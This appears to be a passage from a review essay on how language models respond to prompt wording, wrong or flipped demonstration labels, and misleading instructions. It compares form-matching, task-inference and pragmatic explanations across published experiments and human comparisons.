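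The Stanford AI Lab post shows how easily the theory can be made to fit different results. It treats the small effect of random labels in demonstrations as support for the theory, because the inputs and format still point to the task. It also cites as support a finding that a model did arithmetic better with numbers that were frequent in its training data, although form-matching predicts this at least as directly. When GPT-3 learned an unnatural task, matching sports with animals, the post suggests that the model might have combined several familiar concepts. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they leave few results that would have counted against the theory.

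A stricter test would measure the weight of a wording in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. In the film-review example, wording A provides 20 times as much evidence as wording B, and each demonstration multiplies the evidence by five. Two demonstrations multiply it by 25, which slightly outweighs the difference in wording. Wording B with two demonstrations should therefore score about the same as wording A with none (90.7% and 89.7%), and wording B with three about the same as wording A with one (94.1% and 93.8%). If wording and demonstrations traded off at a constant rate in a real model, across many wordings, that would be good evidence that the model treats wording as evidence about the task, because form-matching gives no reason to expect a constant rate.

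## Experiments with wrong labels and altered formats in the examples

If demonstrations are evidence about the task, one with a wrong label should be evidence against the intended task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong labels reduced the performance of the models of the time surprisingly little. Later work has narrowed that result a good deal, but the result still matters to the dispute between form-matching and task inference because both accounts can explain it.

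### The random-label result

Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. One of them, MetaICL, was GPT-2 trained further on many labelled datasets, each formatted as a series of demonstrations, to improve its in-context learning. The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice.

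The paper speaks of 12 models because each of the six chose its answers in two ways. The direct method picks the label with the highest value of

P(label | demonstrations, input),

while the channel method picks the label with the highest value of

P(input | demonstrations, label).

In other words, the channel method looks for the label that makes the text of the question most probable.

A standard prompt had 16 demonstrations with correct labels. For the main comparison, Min and colleagues kept the inputs but chose each label at random from the task's possible labels, so about half would be wrong in a two-label task. This lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. MetaICL's scores fell by less than a point. Prompts with random labels still did clearly better than prompts with no demonstrations.

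Making every label wrong also did little harm in most of the cases tested. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

With the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and one other model did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with gold labels, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. The averages also hide some large effects. For example, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset. GPT-3, by far the largest model, was tested on only six of the datasets.

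### Taking the demonstrations apart

Min and colleagues then altered other parts of the demonstrations to see where the benefit came from. The examples below are from the financial news dataset, whose labels are "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

| Version | Example of a demonstration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." → neutral | The standard for comparison |
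| Random labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." → negative | 0–5 points below gold labels |
| Text from elsewhere, random labels | "Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition." → neutral | 3–16 points below random labels, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Random English words as labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." → wave | 5–16 points below random labels with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
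| Inputs alone | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." | Close to no demonstrations, or worse |
| Labels alone | neutral | Close to no demonstrations, or worse |

The text from elsewhere consisted of sentences from a large collection of web news, about as long as the real inputs. Min and colleagues suggest that inputs of the right kind help because they make the task more like ordinary text prediction, in which a passage usually stays on the same subject.

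The version with English words used as many words as there were labels and paired them with the inputs at random. This hurt the direct method much more than the channel method, probably because a model using the channel method is given each possible label and predicts the input, so it never has to produce a label.

A prompt that contained 16 relevant sentences without labels, or 16 labels from the right label space without sentences, helped little or not at all. Yet when Min and colleagues paired the labels with unrelated sentences, MetaICL classified almost as well as it had with real demonstrations.

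This is the source of the paper's claim that models can keep up to 95% of the gain from demonstrations. The gain is the difference between the score with gold-labelled demonstrations and the score with no demonstrations. If demonstrations raised a model's score from 40 to 60, keeping 95% of the gain would mean scoring 59. The 95% figure applies to MetaICL with the direct method on classification tasks; for multiple choice it was 82%. With the channel method, MetaICL and GPT-J kept 75–87% of the gain when the prompt paired relevant inputs with random English words.

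MetaICL showed all these patterns more strongly than the other models. Min and colleagues think its extra training taught it to rely on the easiest cues, such as the layout and the label space, and to ignore how inputs were matched to labels, which is harder to use. The training data may also have contributed, because if nearly all its labels were correct, MetaICL could have done well in training without learning to handle wrong ones.

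### What "format" means in these experiments

Min and colleagues conclude that format is one of the main sources of the benefit from demonstrations. By format they mean the pairing of inputs with labels, not colons, spacing or phrasing. Removing the labels deletes half of every demonstration, which is a much bigger change than the missing colons in the study by Sclar and colleagues.

The experiments did not test punctuation. GPT-2's prompts had a space between the input and the label, most of the other models' prompts had a line break, and these separators stayed the same in every condition. The closest test of wording compared bare templates with fuller ones, which added phrases such as "The question is:" and "The answer is:". The fuller templates were not consistently better, and random labels lowered performance only slightly with either kind.

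Another variant shows how hard it is to separate format from content. Min and colleagues replaced the input of every demonstration with the test question and gave each copy a random label. This version did worse than most of the others, even though its inputs were highly relevant. They suggest that the model may treat text repeated before every label as part of the separator between demonstrations. If so, changing the content of the demonstrations also changed their effective format.

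### Copying a pattern or locating a task

The form-matching account explains these results by proposing that, after 16 pairs of a text and a label, the model continues the pattern by adding another label. Min and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why the pairing matters.

Copying a pattern explains why the model produces a label, but not why the label is usually right. When the labels are random, nothing in the prompt connects good news with the word "positive", so the model must have learned that connection in training. Form-matching can allow for this, since "positive" and cheerful words often occur together in ordinary text, but then the model relies on more than the prompt's layout.

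On the task-inference account, the demonstrations help the model locate a task it has already learned. In sentiment classification, for example, the inputs, the label space and the pairing of inputs with labels identify the task, and the model then applies what it has learned about sentiment. The Stanford AI Lab post therefore treats randomizing the labels as removing one source of evidence and adding some noise.

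This understates the problem that wrong labels pose for a Bayesian. Unlike a missing label, which provides no evidence, a wrong label is evidence against the usual task, and 16 demonstrations can provide a lot of it.

### How much wrong labels should count

Suppose there are two labels, and under the usual task each text has the right label 90% of the time. A rival hypothesis is that the labels are random, in which case each one is right half the time. If 8 of 16 labels are wrong, the evidence for random labels over the usual task is

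0.5¹⁶ / (0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸) ≈ 3,500 to 1.

If all 16 are wrong, a better hypothesis is that someone has flipped the labels, so that the wrong label appears 90% of the time. The evidence for this over the usual task is

0.9¹⁶ / 0.1¹⁶ = 9¹⁶ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.

A Bayesian reader could ignore the wrong labels if it gave random or flipped labels a low enough prior probability. A prior that low might be reasonable for random labels. For flipped labels, the prior would have to be below about one in 10¹⁵, and no collection of training text is large enough to show that anything is that rare.

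The reader might instead treat labels as very noisy. It might expect each label to be right with 60% probability under the usual task, and wrong with 60% probability under flipping. In that case, 8 wrong labels out of 16 would favour random labels over the usual task by only 1.4 to 1. If all 16 were wrong, they would still favour flipping over the usual task by about 660 to 1, but a moderately low prior on flipping could outweigh that. Such a reader would also learn very little from correct labels.

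The random-label result is less of a problem for task inference than the ratio of 3,500 to 1 suggests, because accuracy depends only on which label is more probable. Suppose the reader considers the usual task and random labels equally likely at first. After 8 wrong labels out of 16, the usual task has a weight of about 1 in 3,500, and the probability of the right answer is

(0.5 × 3,545 + 0.9 × 1) / 3,546 ≈ 0.5001.

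The reader is almost completely unsure but still slightly favors the right label, so a scoring program would mark the answer correct. Accuracy could therefore stay the same while the model's confidence fell sharply.

Random labels will sometimes be mostly wrong by chance, and then they begin to look flipped. If the prior odds on flipping were one in a million, a Bayesian would switch to the flipped rule when at least 12 of the 16 labels were wrong, which would happen in about 4% of prompts. A small average loss from random labels is therefore roughly what task inference predicts. It is much harder to explain why MetaICL and GPT-J did so well in some tests when every label was wrong.

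Even there, the demonstrations did not always follow a clear alternative rule. For tasks with three labels, Min and colleagues chose at random between the two wrong ones, and multiple-choice questions have no fixed labels to swap. The only consistent rule was to give a wrong answer, and a reader might well consider that less likely than a simple swap of two labels.

### Large effects behind a small average

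*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged the original result within months. The researchers varied the share of correct labels in the demonstrations and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels).

Across 17 classification datasets, the average slope with the direct method was about 0.31, so replacing all the correct labels with wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On one set of hate-speech messages, GPT-J's accuracy differed by up to 80 points between correct and incorrect labels. The datasets with the flattest slopes were mostly ones on which the models performed badly anyway.

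The choice of method explains some of the difference from the earlier study. Wrong labels mattered less when the researchers used the channel method or corrected the probabilities for a model's general preference for certain labels. They measured accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues used macro-F1 for classification, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

Accuracy can exaggerate the effect on unbalanced datasets. If most messages are harmless, flipping the labels means that most demonstrations are labelled "hate". A model that repeats the most common label in the prompt will then misclassify most test messages, even if it has learned nothing about which label goes with which text. To check this, the researchers balanced the labels in the demonstrations. The average slope on the unbalanced datasets was then 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for the larger GPT-NeoX, so the pairing of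 text and label still mattered.

Min and colleagues added a note on this study to their paper and acknowledged that individual datasets can behave differently from the average.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Both groups could be right if models use demonstrations in more than one way. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, in which the model identifies a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new connection between inputs and labels. If a model only recognises tasks, then

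P(label | question, input–label pairs) = P(label | question, inputs, labels),

where the right-hand side does not record which label went with which input. Shuffling the labels would make no difference to such a model.

The experiments tested task recognition and task learning separately on 16 datasets. In the recognition test, the examples had random labels, so the models could not learn the correct labels from them. In the learning test, each class had a consistent but meaningless label, such as a number, and the prompt contained no wording that described the task. The models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters.

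With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well as with the normal labels. Judging whether one sentence follows from another was harder to learn than judging sentiment.

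Min and colleagues ran most of their tests on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, which rely mostly on recognizing the task. This explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

However, the distinction between recognizing a task and learning one is not sharp. A model that learns to write 1 for a good review and 0 for a bad one may be using its existing knowledge of sentiment and learning only what to call the two classes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced kind of recognition. In Bayesian terms, recognition may apply to tasks with a high prior, and learning to tasks that combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

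*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that in-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger. This is some evidence that they are different abilities, though a single mechanism could also face a trade-off between relying on its prior and on the prompt.

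### Flipped labels

Random labels leave a model with no new rule to learn, so it can do well by relying on what it learned in training. If the labels are flipped instead, so that every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", the examples show a new rule that conflicts with the usual meaning of the words, and the model can follow only one of the two.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations of each class and flipped the labels. They scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy well below 50% would show that a model had adopted the flipped rule. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing,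 and smaller models' accuracy fell only slightly.

Instruction tuning made models less likely to reverse familiar labels. With flipped labels in the examples, PaLM's accuracy against the correct labels fell to 31%, but the accuracy of Google's instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". It could therefore learn a rule from examples, so its resistance to flipped labels must have come from the meanings of the words. On the pragmatic account, one possible reason is that a helpful reader might take a "positive" label on a hostile review as the writer's mistake and answer correctly anyway.

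Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, questioned the sharp division between large and small models. They measured probabilities as well as accuracy on nine tasks, using from zero demonstrations up to as many as fit within the model's length limit. When a model did better than guessing with gold labels, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave the right answer. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the average log probability of the right answer fell by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on AG News, equivalent to multiplying a typical probability by 0.60 and 0.45.

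Accuracy often changed less than the probabilities did, as expected from the Bayesian calculation above. Kossen and colleagues also found that random labels did more harm in longer prompts, which fits the calculation too. With the same prior of one in a million, a Bayesian would mistake random labels for flipped ones in about 24% of prompts with 100 demonstrations, compared with 4% of prompts with 16. Min and colleagues ran their main comparison with 16 demonstrations and did not report probabilities, so they would have missed most of these effects.

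To rule out recognition of a familiar task, Kossen and colleagues had models identify which of two members of the research team had written a private message. The messages had never been public. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than chance, and the larger ones did better. The models may have known in general how writing styles differ, but they had to learn from the prompt which style belonged to whom.

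Models of all sizes partly learned flipped labels, but they remained less certain than with the normal labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped helping. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped with short prompts but not with long ones. When Kossen and colleagues used A and B as labels, models learned either assignment equally easily. They learned these labels more slowly than the usual ones but faster than flipped ones, so flipped labels were hard to learn because of what the words normally mean.

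An ideal Bayesian would not level off in this way, because each flipped label would add evidence until the prior no longer mattered. Under the earlier assumptions, even eight flipped labels would favour the flipped rule by about 43 million to 1. The models also did not give all the evidence equal weight. When a prompt contained equal numbers of normal and flipped demonstrations, they tended to follow whichever kind came last.

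Recent studies still disagree about how well models learn flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that small models cannot learn them. On film reviews from SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correctly labelled demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. With the flipped demonstrations, it followed the flipped rule 52.6% of the time, about as often as the correct one. On one three-label inference task, its accuracy with wrong labels was 58.9%, close to the 60.9% it scored with no demonstrations.

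These figures show that eight demonstrations were not enough, a weaker conclusion than Krishna Kumar's. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit online advertising, also found that flipped labels worked badly with fewer than 16 demonstrations. With more, they worked as well as the original labels or slightly better. Bigelow and colleagues likewise needed many more demonstrations to switch the meanings of sentiment labels than to change a model's apparent personality.

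A network's design does not seem to determine whether it can learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared Transformers with state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary, and with hybrids of the two. All of them, including models with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels to some extent on tasks about the content of a text. But some simple reversals are difficult. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) had a model say whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The model did poorly with demonstrations alone and much better with fine-tuning, which changes its weights.

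### Where the original finding stands

Correct labels barely matter in some cases where the model already knows the task and the labels have their usual meanings, but we can no longer treat this as a general rule.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) repeated the random-label test on newer base models. The models had to match descriptions to one of four animals, so guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 78–92% with a balanced set of correct labels and 45–73% with random ones. The loss varied widely even between models of about the same size. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 78% to 73%, which is consistent with the 2022 study, but Pythia-1B fell from 78% to 46%.

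The choice of labels in the prompt had an even larger effect. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, accuracy on questions with a different answer fell to 0% in the four-animal task. Liu also labelled each demonstration with one of five nonsense words, chosen at random. Four models gave 42–67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog", even when "dog" was the right answer.

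Liu's argument that the result with nonsense words counts against the Bayesian account is unconvincing. Liu reasons that varied nonsense should tell a model nothing about the task, but eight demonstrations that all end in a nonsense word are strong evidence that the next one will too. A Bayesian learner that considered such a task possible would soon favour it. Liu accepts the same reasoning for repeated labels, which suggest a task whose answer never changes.

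The effect of order is harder to explain with a simple Bayesian account. Adding one corrective demonstration just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but putting the same demonstration first had no effect. Kossen and colleagues had found a weaker preference for recent evidence.

When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels in their 2022 experiments, they scored models by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers. A model might have been about to write "wave" and still have been marked correct because "neutral" was slightly more probable than "negative". Some of the apparent resistance to strange labels may therefore have come from the scoring, which would fit the measurement account.

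Demonstrations can also control the form of an answer separately from its content. In another of Liu's tests, the labels were "very positive" and "very negative" instead of single words. Without demonstrations, the probability of an answer beginning with "very" was below 0.1%. With them, "very" was always the most probable first word, whether or not the labels favoured one sentiment. The models then chose between "positive" and "negative" separately.

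Some recent results agree with Min and colleagues. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) gave two audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, examples in which the recordings' labels had been swapped. The models still answered in the required form, and in two tasks with few possible labels they relied little on the correct pairing. *Seeing the Unseen* also reproduced Min and colleagues' result for inputs without labels, finding that 32 such examples led to worse performance than none.

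Instructions can make demonstrations almost redundant. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) told GPT-4o what a task was and had it write general rules for classifying examples, such as signs that a hotel review was truthful. Its best rules averaged 68.56% accuracy when it wrote them with 30 demonstrations and 68.62% when it wrote them with none. The description already identified the task, so the demonstrations would have helped only if they contained patterns GPT-4o did not know.

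The labels matter more when demonstrations resemble the question. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories, using the training texts most similar to each one as demonstrations. On the two tasks where this helped most, choosing the most common label among the demonstrations, without a language model, achieved 74–93% of the improvement. When they changed the demonstrations' labels, the models' answers changed accordingly. Min and colleagues chose their demonstrations at random, so each label would have carried much less information about the question.

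Written definitions had much less influence than labels in demonstrations. Mishra and colleagues gave models no demonstrations and reassigned the definitions, so that the description of a rally, for instance, might appear under the label "march". On a set of news reports about protests, Mistral 7B followed the new definition 10.75% of the time and the label's original meaning 55.80% of the time. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled examples improved accuracy but generally didn't make models more likely to follow the definitions. Models applied the labels as redefined much more often when they were given demonstrations that matched the new definitions.

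Most of these recent tests used open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest open models tested had 70 to 72 billion. In older tests, larger models learned better, which suggests that labels would affect the strongest models of 2026 more, but instruction tuning could counteract this.

### What wrong labels reveal about rewording

A wrong label changes the information in a prompt, whereas a rewording is supposed to preserve it. A model could therefore ignore wrong labels and still be very sensitive to wording, and the early results suggest that some models did both. In the 2022 study, random labels typically lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, while the median spread between formats in the study by Sclar and colleagues was 7.5 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is an average loss and the second is the gap between the best and worst of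 ten formats. But if a model did respond more to punctuation than to half its labels being wrong, it would be giving weight to weak evidence and neglecting strong evidence, which would count against task inference with accurate likelihoods.

The label experiments are more directly relevant to rewordings that rename the possible answers. Even changing "positive" to "favourable" alters the label space, and the studies with English words, nonsense words and reassigned definitions all found that models depend heavily on label names. The option symbols had a similar influence in the questionnaires that Schwager and colleagues used.

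Researchers could also combine wrong labels with changes of wording to help distinguish the accounts. If models infer the task, correctly labelled demonstrations should reduce the effect of wording more than randomly labelled ones, because they provide more evidence about the task. If models only match the layout, both kinds should reduce it equally. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports a related result: wrong labels did less harm when the template described the task in more detail. A model that weighed the wording and the labels against each other as evidence would behave this way, but a detailed description could also reduce the influence of labels by making the demonstrations a smaller part of the prompt.

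## Experiments with misleading instructions, and how people read the same wording

Instructions are more direct evidence about a task than demonstrations are. If models use instructions as evidence, false or irrelevant ones should make their performance much worse. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found that these often did no harm, and concluded that models probably do not understand instructions as people do. They had assumed that people would do badly with such instructions. Two years later, they and two colleagues tested this assumption and found it only half right.

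### Five kinds of instruction

The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a passage (the premise, P) implies another statement (the hypothesis, H). Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates in five categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | P Are we justified in saying that "H"? |
| Moderately misleading | P Can that be paraphrased as: "H"? |
| Extremely misleading | P is this a sports news? H |
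| Irrelevant | P If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "H"? |
| Null | P H |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. In most of the experiments, Webson and Pavlick updated a model's weights by training it on 4 to 256 labelled examples written in one template, then tested it with the same template. They used in-context learning for GPT-3, putting 16 examples in its prompt, because OpenAI's quotas severely limited how much they could train it.

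Irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones for every model and every number of examples. Most models did somewhat worse with at least one of the two misleading categories, but GPT-3 did about equally well with every category except the null templates. Nearly all the models did much worse with null templates.

The answer words mattered more than the instruction. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the hypothesis followed than when "no" meant that. Models also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", though the pairs mean much the same here. A misleading template with "yes" and "no" often beat a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". In the later experiments on demonstrations, models also depended heavily on the names of the labels.

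A model can learn a task from labelled examples whatever the instruction says, so tests without examples show the instruction's effect more clearly. In those tests, models without instruction tuning scored little better than chance. T0, an early instruction-tuned model, did better, but its 3-billion-parameter version scored about the same with misleading instructions as with proper ones. The exception was T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version trained on more datasets, whose accuracy differed significantly between instructive templates and every other category.

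Even T0++ scored 78% when the template asked whether the hypothesis was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

### What people do with the same instructions

T0++ also scored 72% with a template whose only "instruction" was a complaint about the inflections of Middle English. Webson and Pavlick wrote that it was difficult to imagine a person doing so well with it. But people scored 79% in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023).

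The follow-up collected responses from 597 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and excluded 93 who finished suspiciously fast. Each person answered one test question with no examples or feedback, then four questions that checked whether they could do the tasks involved. The 194 test questions were based on 22 of the original templates.

Webson and colleagues paired the misleading templates with sentences for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers. In one example, the passage was that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the hypothesis was that a female rabbit is a buck. The instruction was to say whether the two had many similar words. Someone comparing the words would say yes, while someone judging whether the hypothesis was true would say no.

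The researchers report these scores for two of the templates on the inference task. In the first column, a low score means that the person or model followed the instruction.

| | Misleading: asks if the hypothesis has the same meaning as the passage | Irrelevant: complains about inflections |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 79% |
| T0++ | 100% | 83% |
| Flan-T5 | 60% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
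| GPT-4 | 100% | 75% |

Across the misleading templates, people usually did the task they were given, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but its results varied considerably between templates, and it did not behave like people on the template in the table.

Models' success with irrelevant instructions is therefore no longer evidence that they read prompts differently from people. The result for misleading instructions is still evidence of a difference, and the follow-up strengthens that evidence by confirming that people do follow such instructions.

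People probably coped with the irrelevant templates because the hypothesis stood in quotation marks, followed by a question mark, and the only possible answers were yes and no. Most readers would take that as a question about whether the hypothesis was true. People did less well with null templates, which had no such punctuation. Punctuation also had a large effect on the models in the 2021 study when the template was irrelevant, but a much smaller one when it was instructive. Task inference predicts this difference, since a question mark should matter most when little else identifies the task.

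The comparison has some weaknesses. Webson and colleagues chose easy sentences and added a line break after the passage to help human readers, so the 79% and the earlier 72% come from slightly different tests. Each model score is also based on only five or twelve questions.

A small pilot study gave people 32 questions in a row. One student received the paraphrase instruction and, after each answer, learned whether it was right on the inference task. The student soon worked out that the real question was whether the passage supported the statement. A second student received the same instruction but no feedback, and kept judging paraphrases. A third was asked about grammar, also without feedback. This student noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical and began to wonder whether "grammatically correct" also covered being true to the passage.

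Only eight students received feedback, and one of them never settled on a single task. But the pilot still weakens the 2021 results for models that had seen labelled examples. A model that learns inference from examples, despite an instruction about paraphrase, has done much the same as the first student. The models' behaviour without examples is harder to defend, because they had no evidence that the instruction was wrong.

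### Why equivalent wordings can convey different things

The pragmatic account rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means saying enough, saying what is true, keeping to the point and being clear. If a remark seems to break one of these rules, listeners look for a reason before they decide the speaker has stopped cooperating.

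Grice's maxim of manner, his rule about clarity, is the most relevant to rewording. In one of his examples, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" that corresponded closely to the score of a song. The reviewer could have written "sang", so readers conclude that the performance was bad.

The linguists Laurence Horn and Stephen Levinson developed this into a more general principle. People take an ordinary expression to describe an ordinary situation, and an unusual one to mean that something about the situation is unusual. "She stopped the car" suggests that the driver used the brake pedal, whereas "she caused the car to stop" suggests that she stopped it some other way, such as by pulling the handbrake or hitting a wall. Some effects of rare wording on models could therefore be reasonable, provided a person would also infer something from the unusual phrase.

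In "Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames" (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie applied a similar idea to logically equivalent descriptions. They argued that these may still convey different information, because speakers do not choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full earlier, and half full if it was empty. The choice of phrase reveals the speaker's reference point, which is the level they are comparing the present one to.

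Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. As an invented example, suppose speakers say "half empty" 60% of the time when the glass used to be full and 20% of the time when it used to be empty, and that both histories are equally likely beforehand. Someone who hears "half empty" should then be 75% confident that the glass used to be full, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the listener learned that the speaker had chosen the phrase by tossing a coin, the probability should return to 50%.

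The pragmatic account uses the same calculation as task inference, with the speaker's situation or purpose in place of the task, but its likelihoods come from regularities that competent speakers of the language know. People should therefore respond to those regularities too. A model could also learn regularities that no reader would recognise, such as a link between a certain kind of spacing and a certain dataset. Comparing models with people is the best way to tell the two kinds of regularity apart.

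### Two questions with the same literal answer

Suppose a prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at the party, then asks one of these questions:

- Is it incorrect that Savir might be at the party?
- Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?

Taken literally, both questions are about whether the conclusion is wrong, and the right answer to both is no. But the first sounds like someone checking for a mistake, while the second sounds like someone who already believes that Savir might come and wants agreement, much like "Isn't it correct that…?" A person who answers yes to the second probably means that the conclusion is correct.

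Hasan and colleagues compared "incorrect" with "not correct", and "invalid" with "not valid", on 29 models. Scored by the literal meaning, the models averaged 52.3% accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

Readers can use the published accuracies and shares of yes answers to estimate how often a model said yes to valid and to invalid conclusions.

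| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid": yes to valid conclusions | Yes to invalid conclusions | "Not correct" or "not valid": yes to valid conclusions | Yes to invalid conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4% | 28% | 81% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 54% | 96% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters) | 4% | 27% | 92% | 30% |

When the question used "not correct" or "not valid", Opus and Gemma mostly answered yes to valid conclusions and no to invalid ones. Those answers are right if one reads the question as a request for agreement. Much of these models' drop in accuracy may therefore come from scoring a sensible reading as an error.

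But pragmatics does not explain all the results. Models scored 56.5% on "Is it not probable that…?", about the same as on the questions with "incorrect" or "false", and 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?". Both questions can sound like requests for agreement, and an English speaker might well treat them the same way. Hasan and colleagues did not put the questions to people, so nobody knows how much people's answers would shift.

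### Which changes pragmatics could explain

Some changes to a prompt give a reader much more to go on than others.

| Change | What a reader might infer | Could pragmatics explain a different answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice, such as "saved" or "lost" | The speaker's reference point or attitude | Yes |
| Question form, such as "Is it not correct that…?" | The answer the speaker expects | Yes |
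| Politeness and tone | How firm the request is, or how formal the reply should be | Yes for the style or length of the answer, seldom for its content |
| Order of the options | Perhaps that the first is the most usual | Sometimes |
| Typing errors | Haste, or little practice in the language | Seldom, unless a word becomes unclear |
| Option symbols, such as 1 and 2 or A and B | Very little | Hardly ever |
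| Separators and spacing | Nothing, unless they change which words belong together | Hardly ever |

Making an instruction more polite can justify some changes in the response but not others. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes experiments in which Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models moral dilemmas and replaced the instruction "Respond with one word only." with "Can you respond with one word only?" English speakers often make requests by asking about someone's ability, and the question form is softer, so a person might reasonably respond to it with a longer answer. But the models' moral judgements also changed, even though the tone of a request about length gives no information about whom to save.

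Oh and Demberg also relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed many of the models' preferences. Form-matching can explain this, but pragmatics offers no plausible explanation.

### Survey questions

Survey researchers have long known that small changes to a question affect people's answers, so surveys are a useful test of whether the same changes, and only those, affect models' answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on 2,578 pairs of questions, based on surveys by the Pew Research Center. They collected 50 answers to each question from each model.

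Some pairs made a change that usually affects people:

- asking respondents to agree with a statement, which makes agreement more likely
- asking whether something should be forbidden where the original asked whether it should be allowed
- reversing the order of the options, since people tend to favour those at the top of a written list
- adding "don't know", which draws people away from the middle option
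- removing the middle option, which sends people to the mild options on either side.

Other pairs introduced a wrong letter, two swapped letters, or a word with its middle letters scrambled. Earlier research suggests people can read past these spelling errors.

In Tjuatja and colleagues' study, no model changed in the human direction on all five of the rewordings that bias people's answers, and every model changed significantly in response to some of the misspellings. The base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was the most like people, but misspellings still affected its answers to the questions used to test three of the five biases. The researchers also looked at uncertainty, because wording has less effect on people who are confident of their opinions. In seven of the nine models, they found no link between how varied the answers to a question were and how much a rewording changed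 them.

Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer, were generally less sensitive than base models to the changes that affect people, but more sensitive to misspellings. In 23 of the 29 cases where both versions of a Llama 2 model changed significantly, the effect was larger in the version trained on human feedback.

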